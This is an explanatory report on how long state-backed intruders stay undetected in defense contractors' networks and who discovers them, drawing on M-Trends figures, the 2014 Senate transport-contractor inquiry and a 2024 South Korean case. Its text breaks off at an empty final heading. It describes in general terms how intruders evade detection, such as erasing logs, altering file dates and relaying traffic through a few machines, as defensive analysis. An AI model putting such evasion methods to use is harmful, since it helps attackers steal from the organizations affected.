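# How long state hackers stay unnoticed in defense contractors, and who finds them

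## State intruders, defense contractors and the ways a break-in comes to light

In cyber espionage against defense contractors, hackers working for a foreign state secretly copy files and email from the companies that equip and serve a country's armed forces. Intruders have stayed inside these companies' networks for months and sometimes years, and the companies have often first learned of them from a government agency or from a security company that was investigating another victim. Specialists use "dwell time" to mean the time from the first known evidence of an intruder to the discovery of the intrusion. The median dwell time for espionage cases was 122 days, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

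A company can be a defense contractor without building weapons. The Pentagon's definition of the "defense industrial base", quoted in Terry Kalka's *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, covers domestic and foreign organizations, at all levels, that research, design, produce, deliver or maintain military systems and their parts, along with suppliers of software and other critical services. It includes a machine shop that makes one component of a missile, and it can include an airline. Private carriers supply more than 90 percent of the US military's capacity to move passengers, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*. Some contractors are "cleared", meaning the government has approved them to hold classified information. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, puts the number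 of cleared facilities at more than 12,500.

### Why an ordinary company network is worth entering

Contractors process classified information on separate systems that the government has to authorize. They do the rest of their work on ordinary company networks, which also hold a great deal of militarily valuable information. *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), issued jointly by CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), describes two years of Russian intrusions into large and small contractors. The intruders took only unclassified material, but from it they learned vehicle specifications, plans for communications infrastructure, how far along American weapons platforms were and when the military planned to field them.

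Much of this came from email. Contract awards are often public, but employees' emails to each other and to their government customers contain research details, program updates and funding status. In one 2021 compromise, the intruders copied hundreds of documents about a company's products, relationships with other countries, and internal personnel and legal matters. The agencies noted that such documents can also help a foreign intelligence service choose people to recruit.

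Military logistics depends heavily on unclassified systems. The commander responsible for moving US troops and supplies estimated that over 90 percent of the Defense Department's deployment and distribution transactions passed through these systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

A weapons program runs for years, and its drawings, test results and schedules keep changing, so a state that wants to follow the program needs to steal files more than once. CISA and its partners saw Russian groups repeatedly copy email and data from the networks they got into. A state may also want to stay because the access it uses to copy files in peacetime could be used to disrupt a supplier in a war. The Senate committee worried about footholds in shipping companies and airlines for that reason. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*,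 Luke McNamara, an analyst at Google, named both research theft and "staging access" as aims of these campaigns.

An intruder of this sort is usually called an "advanced persistent threat", or APT, meaning a skilled, patient group that usually works for a state. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin worked at the contractor Lockheed Martin, one of the main targets, when they wrote *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The paper describes adversaries with the training and money to run campaigns over several years. Groups linked to China now carry out the most espionage against the sector by volume, according to a Google analysis reported by SecurityWeek.

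### The stages of an intrusion and the traces they leave

Defenders divide an intrusion into stages because each stage leaves different evidence. In SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, a Lockheed Martin analyst used seven phases. Six simpler stages cover the same activity: entry, foothold, spread, collection, exfiltration and continued access.

In July 2026, an employee of a European naval shipbuilder let in APT28, a group within Russian military intelligence, by opening a Word document attached to an email. *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the break-in using findings from the security firm Symantec. This kind of entry leaves behind the email and a record of a program starting on the employee's computer. If intruders guess passwords instead, the login records show failed attempts across many accounts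 and then a success. The contractor and any outside company that hosts its email are best placed to see this evidence. Entry through an edge device, such as a firewall or remote-access gateway at the network's border, may leave much less evidence because these machines often cannot run monitoring software. Google estimates that Chinese espionage groups have exploited more than two dozen previously unknown flaws in such equipment since 2020, according to Resilience Media.

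*Foothold.* An infected computer is of little use until the intruders can direct it, so the malware contacts a command server, an outside computer through which they send instructions and collect stolen data. The firm may have a record of the outgoing connection, and the server has a record of the firm. Whoever rents out the server, or later inspects it, may find connections from many victims. The connection can be hard for the firm to spot. Recorded Future's *BlueDelta Targets Defense and Diplomacy with HOOKEDGE* (2026) found that APT28 ran its commands through a legitimate web service, so that the traffic blended with normal browsing.

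An *indicator of compromise* is a trace that links activity on a network to a known intruder, typically the address of a command server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Indicators help determine who finds intruders, because an investigator can extract one from the first victim and a hundred other firms can then search their own records for it. Kalka reports that the Pentagon's sharing program sent out 131,000 indicators in fiscal year 2025. An indicator only helps, however, if somebody has already caught the intruder once and the intruder uses the same address or file again.

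From the first computer, the intruders move toward the directory, the central system that holds a company's accounts and controls what each can open. The *Technical Report about the Espionage Case at RUAG*, from the Swiss government's cyber center MELANI, describes how this happened at the defense firm RUAG. The attackers moved very patiently and built a small hierarchy of infected machines. A few communicated with the command servers. The rest received commands and returned stolen data through those few, and never contacted the outside themselves. Someone watching only the network's border would have noticed, at best, a handful of the infected computers. The signs of spread are connections between internal machines that have no reason to communicate, and attempts to copy the directory's store of passwords. Almost no one except the firm, or a security company whose software runs on its computers,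 can see these.

*Collection.* Next the intruders gather the information they came for. If they use an employee's real account, each opened file looks like normal work, and only the overall pattern is odd. The account is used to open far more files than its owner's job requires, or it becomes active after months of disuse. In one case that CISA described, the intruders used an administrator's account to change the permissions of an application the company already had, so that it could read employees' mailboxes and every page on the company's internal document site. Such a change may appear as only one line in an audit log, and only if the company has turned the log on.

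*Exfiltration*, or copying the data out, adds to the firm's egress, which is all the traffic leaving its network. MELANI found that RUAG's record of outgoing web requests showed long quiet phases broken by bursts with many requests and large transfers. This pattern is easy to see in hindsight, but at the time, a burst has to stand out from everything else a large company sends. Exfiltration also leaves evidence outside the firm's control, because the copied files sit on someone else's machine, where a third party may find them.

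Intruders who mean to return keep more than one way back in. Russian state groups kept access to several contractors' networks for at least six months, sometimes without any malware, apparently by logging in with valid passwords. When some victims reset the passwords of the accounts they knew were compromised, the intruders switched to others. Defenders can still detect such intruders by a login from an unexpected place, or by one account being used in two distant cities within an hour. How far back they can look depends on how long the company keeps its logs. CISA and its partners advised contractors to keep important logs for at least 180 days, which is about as long as the stays they had observed. A company that keeps logs for only 180 days and finds an intruder in the seventh month may have already deleted the evidence of the entry.

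Intruders spread and collect data almost wholly inside the victim's network, so if the firm misses this activity, probably nobody else will catch it. They use machines outside the network to gain a foothold and to exfiltrate data, which gives outsiders a chance to learn of a break-in before the victim does.

### Five discovery routes

A *discovery route* is the path by which a victim first learns of an intrusion. Five of them account for the cases that matter here:

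- **The firm's own monitoring.** An employee reports a strange email, security software raises an alarm, or an analyst follows up an odd login.
- **The firm's own government.** An agency finds the company's name or network address in the course of an investigation or through intelligence, and tells the company. This act is *victim notification*.
- **A foreign or partner agency.** Another country's service sees the intrusion first and passes the warning on, often through the victim's own government.
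- **The investigation of another breach.** Investigators at one victim find a command server or a file that leads to the next.
- **The stolen material turning up elsewhere.** Someone comes across the firm's documents or designs in a place where they should not be.

A discovery counts as *external notification* when the organization learns of the break-in from any outsider except the intruder. Intruders are excluded because of extortion: criminals who lock a company's files have to tell the company to get paid, a motive spies don't have. Attackers announced themselves in 14 percent of the cases in the latest figures from the incident-response firm Mandiant.

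Real cases combine several routes to discovery. For example, an allied intelligence service might find a command server and give its address to the FBI, which circulates it to contractors as an indicator of compromise. One contractor searches its logs, finds a match and removes the intruder. Its security team can fairly say that it found the break-in, but the team would not have looked without the tip from abroad.

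The first party to learn of a break-in may not be the one that tells the firm, and others with a stake in the matter may hear from neither. In the year that the Senate committee examined, US agencies knew of nearly all of at least 20 break-ins at transport contractors, while the military command that relied on those contractors had heard of two. Public accounts do not always make the order of events clear. In the European shipbuilder's case, Recorded Future described the malware in August 2026, and Symantec traced the campaign from July 24 to at least September 24. Symantec could not tell whether the intruders had kept their access throughout or whether they had obtained anything sensitive, and Antoniuk does not report when the shipbuilder found out, or from whom.

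This distinction matters in practice because a warning can't help a company until the company receives it, and an agency may have reasons to hold it back, such as protecting its source.

### The American agencies

Most of the well-documented cases are American, and the same few agencies appear in them.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates intrusions inside the United States and normally notifies the victim. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications, which can let it watch an intruder group from the group's end of the connection. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes warnings and helps civilian organizations defend themselves.

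The others belong to the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Each military service has its own investigators, including the Air Force Office of Special Investigations and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. The Air Force office told the Senate Armed Services Committee that when it learns of a break-in at a company, it informs the FBI so that the FBI can notify the victim.

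The Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) examines digital evidence and runs the information-sharing program that Kalka directs, which has more than 1,300 member companies. It also receives the incident reports that most defense contracts require. In *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026), Kalka explains that the Pentagon wants these reports partly because a known theft can be a reason to change how it buys a system or carries out a mission. Contractors must file within 72 hours of discovering an incident, so the rule does not shorten the months before anyone at the company knows about it.

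The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises cleared contractors. Older documents call it the Defense Security Service, which the department merged with two other bodies in 2019 to form the present agency. According to GAO, DCSA's reviews concern the protection of classified information, so they mostly exclude ordinary company networks, but DCSA still receives contractors' reports of suspicious contacts.

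Defense contractors get more official attention than most industries, with agencies that look out for them, a legal duty to report and a steady supply of threat indicators, yet intruders have still stayed in their networks for months. A foreign state might now want the model weights held by advanced AI companies as badly as a weapon design. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. If a defense firm's own monitoring often fails to give the first warning, a company guarding model weights may also first learn of a break-in from someone else.

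## How dwell time is measured and what the published figures show

Dwell time is the number of days between the earliest evidence of an intruder and the intruder's discovery. If an engineer at a parts supplier opens a malicious attachment on March 1 and the supplier's security team notices the intruder on July 1, the dwell time is 122 days. That is also the median for espionage cases in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, which is part of Google Cloud, draws its figures from the break-ins that clients hire it to investigate.

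Both dates can be wrong. The intruder may have arrived before March 1 and left no surviving trace of it, and later writers may disagree about which event counts as the discovery.

### How far back the evidence goes

Investigators can date a break-in only from records that still exist. Many organizations keep logs for just 90 days to save money, according to Google Cloud, and some keep them for 360. Security software on employees' computers often stores its alerts for 180 days or more, but typically keeps detailed records of program activity for only 7 to 30 days. Some intruders stay longer than any of these periods. The average dwell time was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a suspected Chinese group plants on equipment that cannot run security software.

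If logs are the only evidence, the measured dwell time cannot exceed the period that they cover:

measured dwell time = the smaller of (true dwell time, log retention)

If a firm keeps 90 days of logs and finds an intruder after 400 days, its oldest records will already show the intruder's activity. The logs can therefore establish only that the intruder was there for at least 90 days. Anyone compiling statistics must record 90, guess a longer figure or drop the case, and dropping it removes the kind of long stay most typical of espionage. The Swiss investigators of the RUAG break-in had this problem because the company's logs began in September 2014.

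Short logs distort an average more than a median. If every firm's evidence went back exactly 180 days, any longer stay would be recorded as 180 days. That would lower the average, but a true median of 122 days would not change, because half the stays would still be recorded as longer than that. If the evidence went back only 90 days, the measured median would be 90. Mandiant's espionage median is well above 90 days, so in at least half of those cases its investigators must have had evidence that went back further than a standard 90-day log.

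Intruders also destroy evidence. Google Cloud describes a suspected state group that erased its logins from the records of Linux machines, changed the dates on files it had touched, and deleted its malware from disk once the program was running in memory. The group went unnoticed for several years. Mandiant advises firms to copy logs to a central store, where an intruder on one machine cannot alter them, and to keep the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year. A year of logs would still miss about the first month of an average BRICKSTORM case.

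### Which day counts as the discovery

Suppose the FBI calls the parts supplier about an intruder on July 1, the supplier finds the malware on July 20, and a newspaper reports the intrusion on November 1. Counting from March 1, the dwell time is 122 days if discovery means the FBI's call, 141 if it means finding the malware, and 245 if it means the newspaper report. Google Cloud's definition of external notification refers to when an outsider informs the organization, which fits the FBI's call. Someone working from press coverage may have only the November date.

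A tip also doesn't always mean there was a break-in. For the Senate Armed Services Committee's inquiry into transport contractors, the FBI listed 20 events about which it had notified companies in one year. It linked 15 of them to APTs, and the committee could count at least nine of those 15 as successful intrusions. The FBI's list included incidents that seemed serious enough for a warning but had not been confirmed as break-ins.

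An official report can come later still. One contractor in the same inquiry told the Defense Cyber Crime Center about its intrusions four to nearly seven months after discovering them. A researcher who had only the center's records might mistakenly add those months to the dwell time.

If an agency learns of an intrusion and waits before telling the firm, the delay counts as dwell time because the firm still doesn't know. A long dwell time can therefore reflect a slow warning as well as poor monitoring.

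### The figures for 2025

The latest edition of M-Trends covers Mandiant's investigations in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours of work. Across all of them, the median dwell time was 14 days, far below the figure for espionage. Cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities to earn money for their government, had the same median as espionage. The full report from Google Cloud breaks the overall figure down by the way the victim found out:

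| Who alerted the victim | Share of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or security systems | 52% | 9 days |
| An outsider other than the intruder | 34% | 25 days |
| The intruder, typically through a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

One chart in the report puts the figure for outsiders at 26 days, but the text and the main table both have 25.

Intrusions reported by outsiders have longer median dwell times, but this doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders are slower than a firm's own security team. When a firm catches an intruder in the first week, an outsider has nothing left to report, so outsiders mostly report intruders the firm has already missed. The gap also varies a lot. In 2024 the medians were 11 days for outsiders and 10 for internal discovery. In 2025 they were 21 and 19 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but 38 and 7 in Japan and the Asia-Pacific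 region.

Aerospace and defense accounted for at most 7.3 percent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, behind technology, finance, professional services and healthcare. Victims found 52 percent of intrusions themselves, but that figure covers intrusions of every kind, so it doesn't show how often defense firms catch spies. Google Cloud describes one relevant set of cases, involving a suspected Iranian group it calls UNC1549, which mainly targets aerospace and defense. The group kept its access to victims for anywhere from months to more than two years before it was discovered.

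### Why the median has fallen since 2011

Mandiant's overall median dwell time was 416 days in 2011. The table gives the whole series from Google Cloud, with the medians in days. In the last column, external discovery includes everything that wasn't discovered internally, including intrusions revealed by ransom notes.

| Year | All cases | Found internally | Reported by outsiders | Share found internally |
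|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
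| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Some of this is surely real improvement. Victims found 6 percent of intrusions themselves in 2011 and about half in 2025, although the share has gone up and down since 2017 without a clear trend.

Ransomware also lowers the median, because criminals who demand a ransom often reveal themselves within days. When a dataset includes more of these cases, its median drops even if nobody is finding spies any sooner. For example, five espionage cases with dwell times of 60, 90, 122, 200 and 400 days have a median of 122 days. Adding four ransomware cases of 5, 7, 9 and 12 days lowers the median to 60.

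In the 2025 data, however, ransomware explains very little of the difference between 14 days and 122. It made up 13 percent of cases, with a median dwell time of nine days. Victims learned of 41.5 percent of all intrusions within a week, and of 40.5 percent when ransomware is excluded. Most of the other intrusions were short too. For example, many victims breached through SAP or Microsoft SharePoint servers that year caught the intruders when they had done little beyond gaining a foothold and looking around.

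The mix of cases can also raise the median. Google Cloud attributes the rise from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025 largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8 percent the year before. Meanwhile, the median for intrusions that firms discovered themselves fell from 10 days to 9, so the higher overall figure is poor evidence that firms got worse at spotting intruders.

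For espionage, the share of very long stays is probably more useful than the overall median. In 2018, 32 percent of Mandiant's cases had lasted more than six months before discovery, compared with about 12 percent in 2025. This drop doesn't prove that the number of long stays fell, because an increase in quick criminal cases would also lower the percentage.

Press accounts sometimes call these medians averages, as SecurityWeek did with the 229 days for 2013. A few very long stays can raise an average well above the median, and the longest stay that Mandiant found in 2013 lasted six years and three months.

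Mandiant did use an average in its report on APT1, a group it linked to a unit of the Chinese army. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) dates the group's economic espionage back to 2006 and counts 141 victims. According to Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*, the group kept its access to a victim's network for 356 days on average, and for 1,764 days (four years and ten months) in the longest case. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organization over ten months. The Senate committee noted that the group's targets included the aerospace and satellite industries.

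The 356-day figure measures how long APT1 had access, which can differ from dwell time because an intruder may keep access for weeks after the victim notices, or may leave a year before anyone does. The figure also describes one persistent group, whereas Mandiant's annual medians cover every kind of intruder it investigates.

### The intrusions that nobody found

Every figure so far comes from an intrusion that somebody discovered. If a spy copies a contractor's files for three years and leaves unnoticed, the intrusion has no discovery date, so no median includes it. The same is true of intrusions that are still going on undetected. Long, quiet intrusions are the most likely to escape notice altogether, so the published figures probably understate dwell times.

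Mandiant groups its cases by the year it investigated them, so an intrusion that began in 2025 and is discovered in 2029 will count in the 2029 figures. If the number of intrusions is growing, each year's data will include many recent short ones, while the long ones that began at the same time have not yet been discovered.

A successful search can raise the median dwell time, which makes defenders appear to be doing worse. Suppose a security company publishes an indicator of compromise for a backdoor, and 20 contractors search their networks and find intruders who have been there for three years. That year's median goes up, even though the contractors are better off for having found them.

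The Senate inquiry is a small example of how the number of reported intrusions depends on who is looking for them. The committee asked 11 transport contractors about intrusions during roughly the first half of 2013. Eight said they knew of none, and the other three reported 32 between them, including 24 at a single company. The committee pointed out that the eight might have had intruders without knowing it. The company with 24 may have attracted more attacks or had a better security team.

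### Estimating the chance of staying unnoticed

A median gives one point on a curve. To estimate how likely an intruder is to remain unnoticed for a week or a year, one needs an assumption about the rest. The simplest is that the risk of discovery is the same every day, however long the intruder has been inside. The probability of remaining unnoticed after t days is then

P(unnoticed after t days) = exp(−λt)

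where λ is the daily risk. Half of the intruders have been discovered by the median, so exp(−λ × median) = 1/2, and λ = ln 2 / median. For a median of 122 days, λ is about 0.0057, or a little over half a percent per day.

| Days since entry | Intruders still unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 96% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 180 | 36% |
| 365 | 13% |

On these assumptions, an intruder who needs only a week to find and copy something will almost always finish before the victim knows.

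If the risk of detection is constant, as the model assumes, the median dwell time is about 69 percent of the average. APT1's average of 356 days would then correspond to a median of roughly 247 days, close to the median of 243 days for all the cases Mandiant investigated in 2012.

The model's assumption fits Mandiant's data for all types of intrusion poorly. With a median of 14 days, the model predicts that 71 percent of intruders will still be unnoticed after a week, but the actual figure in 2025 was 58.5 percent. It also predicts that about one intruder in 8,000 will go unnoticed for more than six months, but more than one in nine did.

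The model fails because intruders differ. Victims quickly find the careless ones and those who announce themselves, so the intruders who remain after a few months are disproportionately skilled and patient. The risk of detection also changes during an intrusion. It may be high during a large file transfer and close to zero while the intruder does nothing, and it can jump at many firms on the same day when somebody publishes an indicator of compromise.

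Espionage cases are less varied than the whole collection, but they probably follow the same pattern to some extent. If so, fewer than 96 percent of spies are still unnoticed after a week, and more than 13 percent after a year.

The missing cases push in one direction only. Suppose that victims never discover a third of espionage intrusions, and that the rest follow the constant-risk curve with its median of 122 days. Then:

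P(unnoticed after t days) = 1/3 + 2/3 × exp(−λt)

If victims never discovered one-third of intrusions, the median for all intrusions would be 244 days, twice the published figure, and 42 percent would still be unnoticed after a year, instead of 13 percent. If victims never discovered half, there would be no median, because the share still unnoticed would never fall to 50 percent. The one-third is only an illustration, and correcting the published figures properly would require knowing how many intrusions nobody has found.

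### Why the hidden total is hard to estimate

Biologists who cannot count every fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The same reasoning can work with two lists of intrusions:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of intrusions that appear on both, and N is the estimated total, including those on neither list. A small overlap suggests that each list includes only a small part of the total. For two lists of 20 and 13 intrusions, an overlap of ten gives an estimated total of 26, and an overlap of five gives 52.

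The Senate inquiry seems to provide lists of this kind. The FBI knew of 20 intrusions and other events at transport contractors, and Air Force investigators knew of 13, all of which were among the FBI's 20. The formula gives 20 × 13 / 13 = 20, which, taken literally, would mean the FBI had found everything.

The answer is worthless because the formula requires independent lists, meaning that an intrusion's presence on one list must not change its chance of being on the other. The Senate Armed Services Committee gave the Air Force investigators the FBI's 20 events and asked which ones they recognized, so every event they recognized was already on the FBI's list. Lists compiled separately would also have overlapped heavily, because the Air Force office reports the intrusions it finds to the FBI. After adding what contractors had reported, the committee counted about 50 intrusions and other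 events for the year.

The Defense Cyber Crime Center had another list, from contractors in its voluntary reporting program. It knew of ten successful intrusions at six companies, and all six were among the 16 companies on the FBI's list. But neither the center nor the committee could tell whether the two lists described the same intrusions or different ones at the same companies, so the number of intrusions on both lists is unknown. A footnote in the committee's report states that the total known across the government "cannot be determined".

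Only nine of the 79 contractors in the inquiry belonged to the program, and six of those nine had at least one successful intrusion in the year. Among the other 70, the FBI knew of events at ten companies at most. If all 79 had suffered intrusions at the members' rate of two-thirds, the total would be about 53 companies instead of 16. That figure is not a reliable estimate, because firms that join such a program may be more attractive targets than an ordinary trucking or shipping company. Members may also look harder for intrusions, in which case many of the other firms had intruders that nobody knew about.

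Better lists would have to come from groups that search in different ways and don't share their findings. But an agency that finds an intruder can help other potential victims by sharing the indicators widely, and every discovery that follows from them makes the lists less independent. There may also be intrusions that none of the groups can detect, and comparing lists cannot count those.

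## Notification by the contractor's own government

A government agency can learn of a break-in without seeing any part of the victim's network. It may find a contractor's files on the intruders' command server, pick up their traffic or hear from an intelligence source. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* reports that, according to FBI staff, many victims don't know about a break-in until the FBI contacts them. The audit covers warnings between November 2014 and December 2017 and describes the steps the FBI takes between receiving a tip and calling the victim.

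### How a warning reaches the company

The records on a command server may show the FBI the internet address of a victim's computer and the times it connected, but not the victim's name. If the address belongs to an internet provider, the provider has to identify the customer who was using it. A change of ownership can also make the victim harder to identify. In one case in the audit, another company had bought the victim between the intrusion and the warning, and the FBI's two databases listed the victim under different names.

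Another agency that provides a tip may have deliberately left out the victim's name. Intelligence reports can "mask" American identities, including the names of organizations and US internet addresses. The auditors found that the need to protect victims' identities delayed some warnings.

The tip goes to CyWatch, the FBI unit that coordinates the response to cyber incidents. CyWatch rates how serious the incident is and passes the tip to the headquarters supervisor who handles that threat. If the supervisor decides to warn the victim, CyWatch sends a request to the victim's local field office, so the agent who makes contact may know little about the case. When an incident threatens national security, the agencies should first plan the contact in a conference call, ideally within four hours of identifying the incident.

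The supervisor may have a reason to wait, because a company that learns about intruders will probably try to remove them, and the FBI may then lose its chance to watch them. Justice Department guidelines let investigators withhold a warning that would interfere with an investigation. The FBI's Cyber Division has a stricter rule, under which agents must consider warning the victim even then. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the FBI's procedures through a lawsuit. Its *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) summarizes them as calling for notification "even when it may interfere with another investigation". The audit's wording is weaker, because an agent can consider a warning and decide against it.

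The FBI also has to decide how much to tell the company. Other agencies almost always classify the intelligence they send to the FBI as Secret or higher, and most people at the victim company have no clearance. Agents therefore need a "tear-line", a passage with a lower classification that they can share. Experienced agents told the auditors that a useful warning includes the affected internet addresses, the dates of the activity and some detail that the company can search for in its logs. The company needs the dates because many computers in an office usually share one public address, and it has to compare the time of the connection with its internal records to work out which of them contacted the command server.

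Then the agent has to find the right person to notify. Agents prefer to visit in person unless they already know the company. One organization told the auditors that the FBI had notified the wrong contact. Military investigators sometimes notify contractors themselves. In 2007, naval investigators gave the contractor QinetiQ its first warning.

The company doesn't have to cooperate. If it does, it searches its logs and computers for the activity that the agent described. It may find the intruder or a failed attempt. It may also find nothing, because the intruder has left or the logs no longer go back far enough. The FBI often can't tell in advance what the company will find, which is why its database uses the term "targeted entity". Agents also commonly ask for copies of the logs and for permission to monitor the intruder on the company's systems, so a warning helps the FBI collect intelligence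 as well as helping the victim.

### The Senate inquiry of 2014

In April 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began examining how much US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies, knew about break-ins at its contractors. The committee gave the FBI a list of 79 contractors and subcontractors and asked which ones the FBI had notified of an intrusion between June 1, 2012 and May 30, 2013.

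The FBI had notified 16 companies, or about one in five. Six were airlines, two were shipping companies and eight provided technical services and other support. Four of the 16 companies were warned about two separate events, so the FBI's list had 20 events. Fifteen of these were APT cases, including at least nine successful intrusions, and the FBI attributed all 15 to China.

According to a footnote in the committee's report, the company started the discussion with the FBI in only "a small number of cases", and the FBI made the first approach in the rest. The companies it approached may already have known about the intrusions, since a firm can find an intruder and not call the FBI. Six of the 16 companies had reported intrusions to the Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) that year, possibly the same intrusions they discussed with the FBI.

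Only three of the 11 contractors that the committee questioned directly knew of any intrusions. The FBI or the Defense Department linked 11 of their 32 intrusions to APTs, again all from China. One company told the committee that it had too little evidence to say whether an APT was behind four of its intrusions, and the Defense Department later confirmed that one was.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors* explains that the committee added these 11 intrusions to the FBI's nine to reach its total of at least 20 successful APT intrusions. Transportation Command knew of two, and in both cases it had heard from the company, not from any of the agencies that knew.

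The table shows what each agency told the committee about the 79 contractors. The Defense Security Service (now DCSA) and DC3 could not match their records with the FBI's, so their rows may include intrusions that the FBI had not seen.

| Organization | Intrusions and other events it knew of | Linked to a known or suspected APT |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 20 | 15 |
| Air Force Office of Special Investigations | 13 | 11 |
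| DC3 | 10 | 10 |
| Defense Security Service | 8 | 7 |
| Transportation Command | 1 | 1 |

Under a 2011 agreement, the FBI had to tell the Defense Department when it learned that a foreign power had targeted a defense contractor through its computers. It could do so only if it knew the victim was a contractor, and it was still adding the Pentagon's list of about 10,000 cleared companies to its database. Even with that list, the FBI might not have known which part of the military depended on the company. Nobody had told it which contractors were critical. Transportation Command sent it a list on January 30, 2014, when the inquiry was almost over, but that list simply named all 80 companies whose contracts required them to report intrusions.

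The command believed that the rules on sharing sometimes prevented it from learning victims' names, but the committee found no rule that should have done so. Defense agencies needed the FBI's permission to pass on its information, but the FBI had received no requests to share any of the 15 APT cases. The Air Force investigators said that most of the reports they saw described only targeted phishing emails and did not indicate why the intruders had chosen the company. They gave these cases a lower priority because the cases had no clear connection to the Air Force.

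DC3 promised anonymity to the companies in its voluntary reporting program, so its reports normally left out the victim's name. The command could ask for a name if it gave a reason, but it couldn't tell which anonymous reports concerned its own contractors, so it had no reason to give and never asked. The program's rules already allowed DC3 to disclose a name when national security was at stake.

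The contractors' own duty to report did little to keep the command informed. Since 2010 the command had been adding to its contracts a clause that required companies to report intrusions affecting Defense Department information. None of the contractors who discussed the clause with the committee interpreted it the way the command did. The company that reported 24 of the 32 intrusions had the clause in its contract only as an option, which the command had never exercised.

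Even the command's own interpretation left out some important companies. In 2011, by the command's valuation, more than 57 percent of the long-range passenger capacity that airlines had promised for emergencies came from airlines that did almost no such flying for the military in peacetime. These airlines held little military data, so a Chinese intruder could have spent months in their networks without triggering a report.

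In response, the committee proposed a law that would require the Pentagon to identify its "operationally critical contractors" and choose one office to receive all reports of intrusions. General Paul Selva, the head of the command, said the command would make its vendors report suspected breaches, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches*. When DC3 tells the Defense Logistics Agency, a military buyer, about an incident at a supplier, *Cyber incident and compromise reporting* now requires the office that ordered the goods to file a special report and leave all contact with the supplier to the contracting officer.

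Most of the failures the inquiry found happened after a company or an agency already knew about the break-in. These failures left the military uninformed, but not necessarily the victims. The committee counted the FBI's warnings but did not measure how long the intruders had been inside by the time the FBI issued them.

### The South Korean investigation of 2024

In April 2024, South Korean police announced that three North Korean hacking groups, Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky, had been stealing technology from the country's defense firms. Some of the firms did not know they had been hacked until the police contacted them, according to the Korean National Police Agency's press release, *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명* (2024).

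The police had exchanged threat information with other agencies, including the government's cyber crisis team. They recognized the hacking groups by their internet addresses, malware and the way they set up relay servers. Some of the addresses were in Shenyang, China, and matched those from a 2014 attack on South Korea's nuclear power operator, according to The Korea Times' *3 NK hacking groups execute concerted attack* (2024). From January 15 to February 16, 2024, the police, the arms procurement agency and the intelligence service jointly inspected defense firms and helped victims secure their systems.

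The police described three cases. Lazarus broke into a contractor's outward-facing server in November 2022 and reached the internal network through a connection that staff had left open for testing. Lazarus then copied data from six internal computers to a cloud server abroad, and investigators found traces of the stolen files by examining the company's machines and the cloud server. From about October 2022, Andariel stole data from a defense supplier through the account of an employee at an outside maintenance company. Kimsuky took technical files from another supplier's email server between April and July 2023.

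If these companies learned of the break-ins only when the inspection began, the hackers had gone unnoticed for about 14 months in the Lazarus case, 15 in the Andariel case and nine in the Kimsuky case. These are only estimates, because the police did not say which victims had been unaware. For the wider campaign, the police could not establish the exact dates or the full extent of the theft, because communication logs had expired and somebody had deleted traces of the leaks.

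Press reports disagree about how many firms were unaware of the attacks. The Korea Times reported about ten victims, all of them unaware. KED Global's *N.Korean hackers attack South’s arms makers for tech data* (2024) says that the hackers attacked 83 contractors and that none of them knew. Antoniuk, in *Familiar North Korean groups cited in cyberattacks against South Korean defense firms*, also gives the figure of 83, citing local media, but follows the police in saying that only some of the firms were unaware.

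The figure of 83 may be a misunderstanding. *North Korea's 3 Hacking Groups Launch All-Out Cyberattacks*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives 83 as the total number of defense companies in South Korea and reports break-ins at about ten of them. The police release contains neither number. The best-supported account is that about ten firms were broken into and that an unknown number of them first learned of it from the police.

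### American programs in 2025 and 2026

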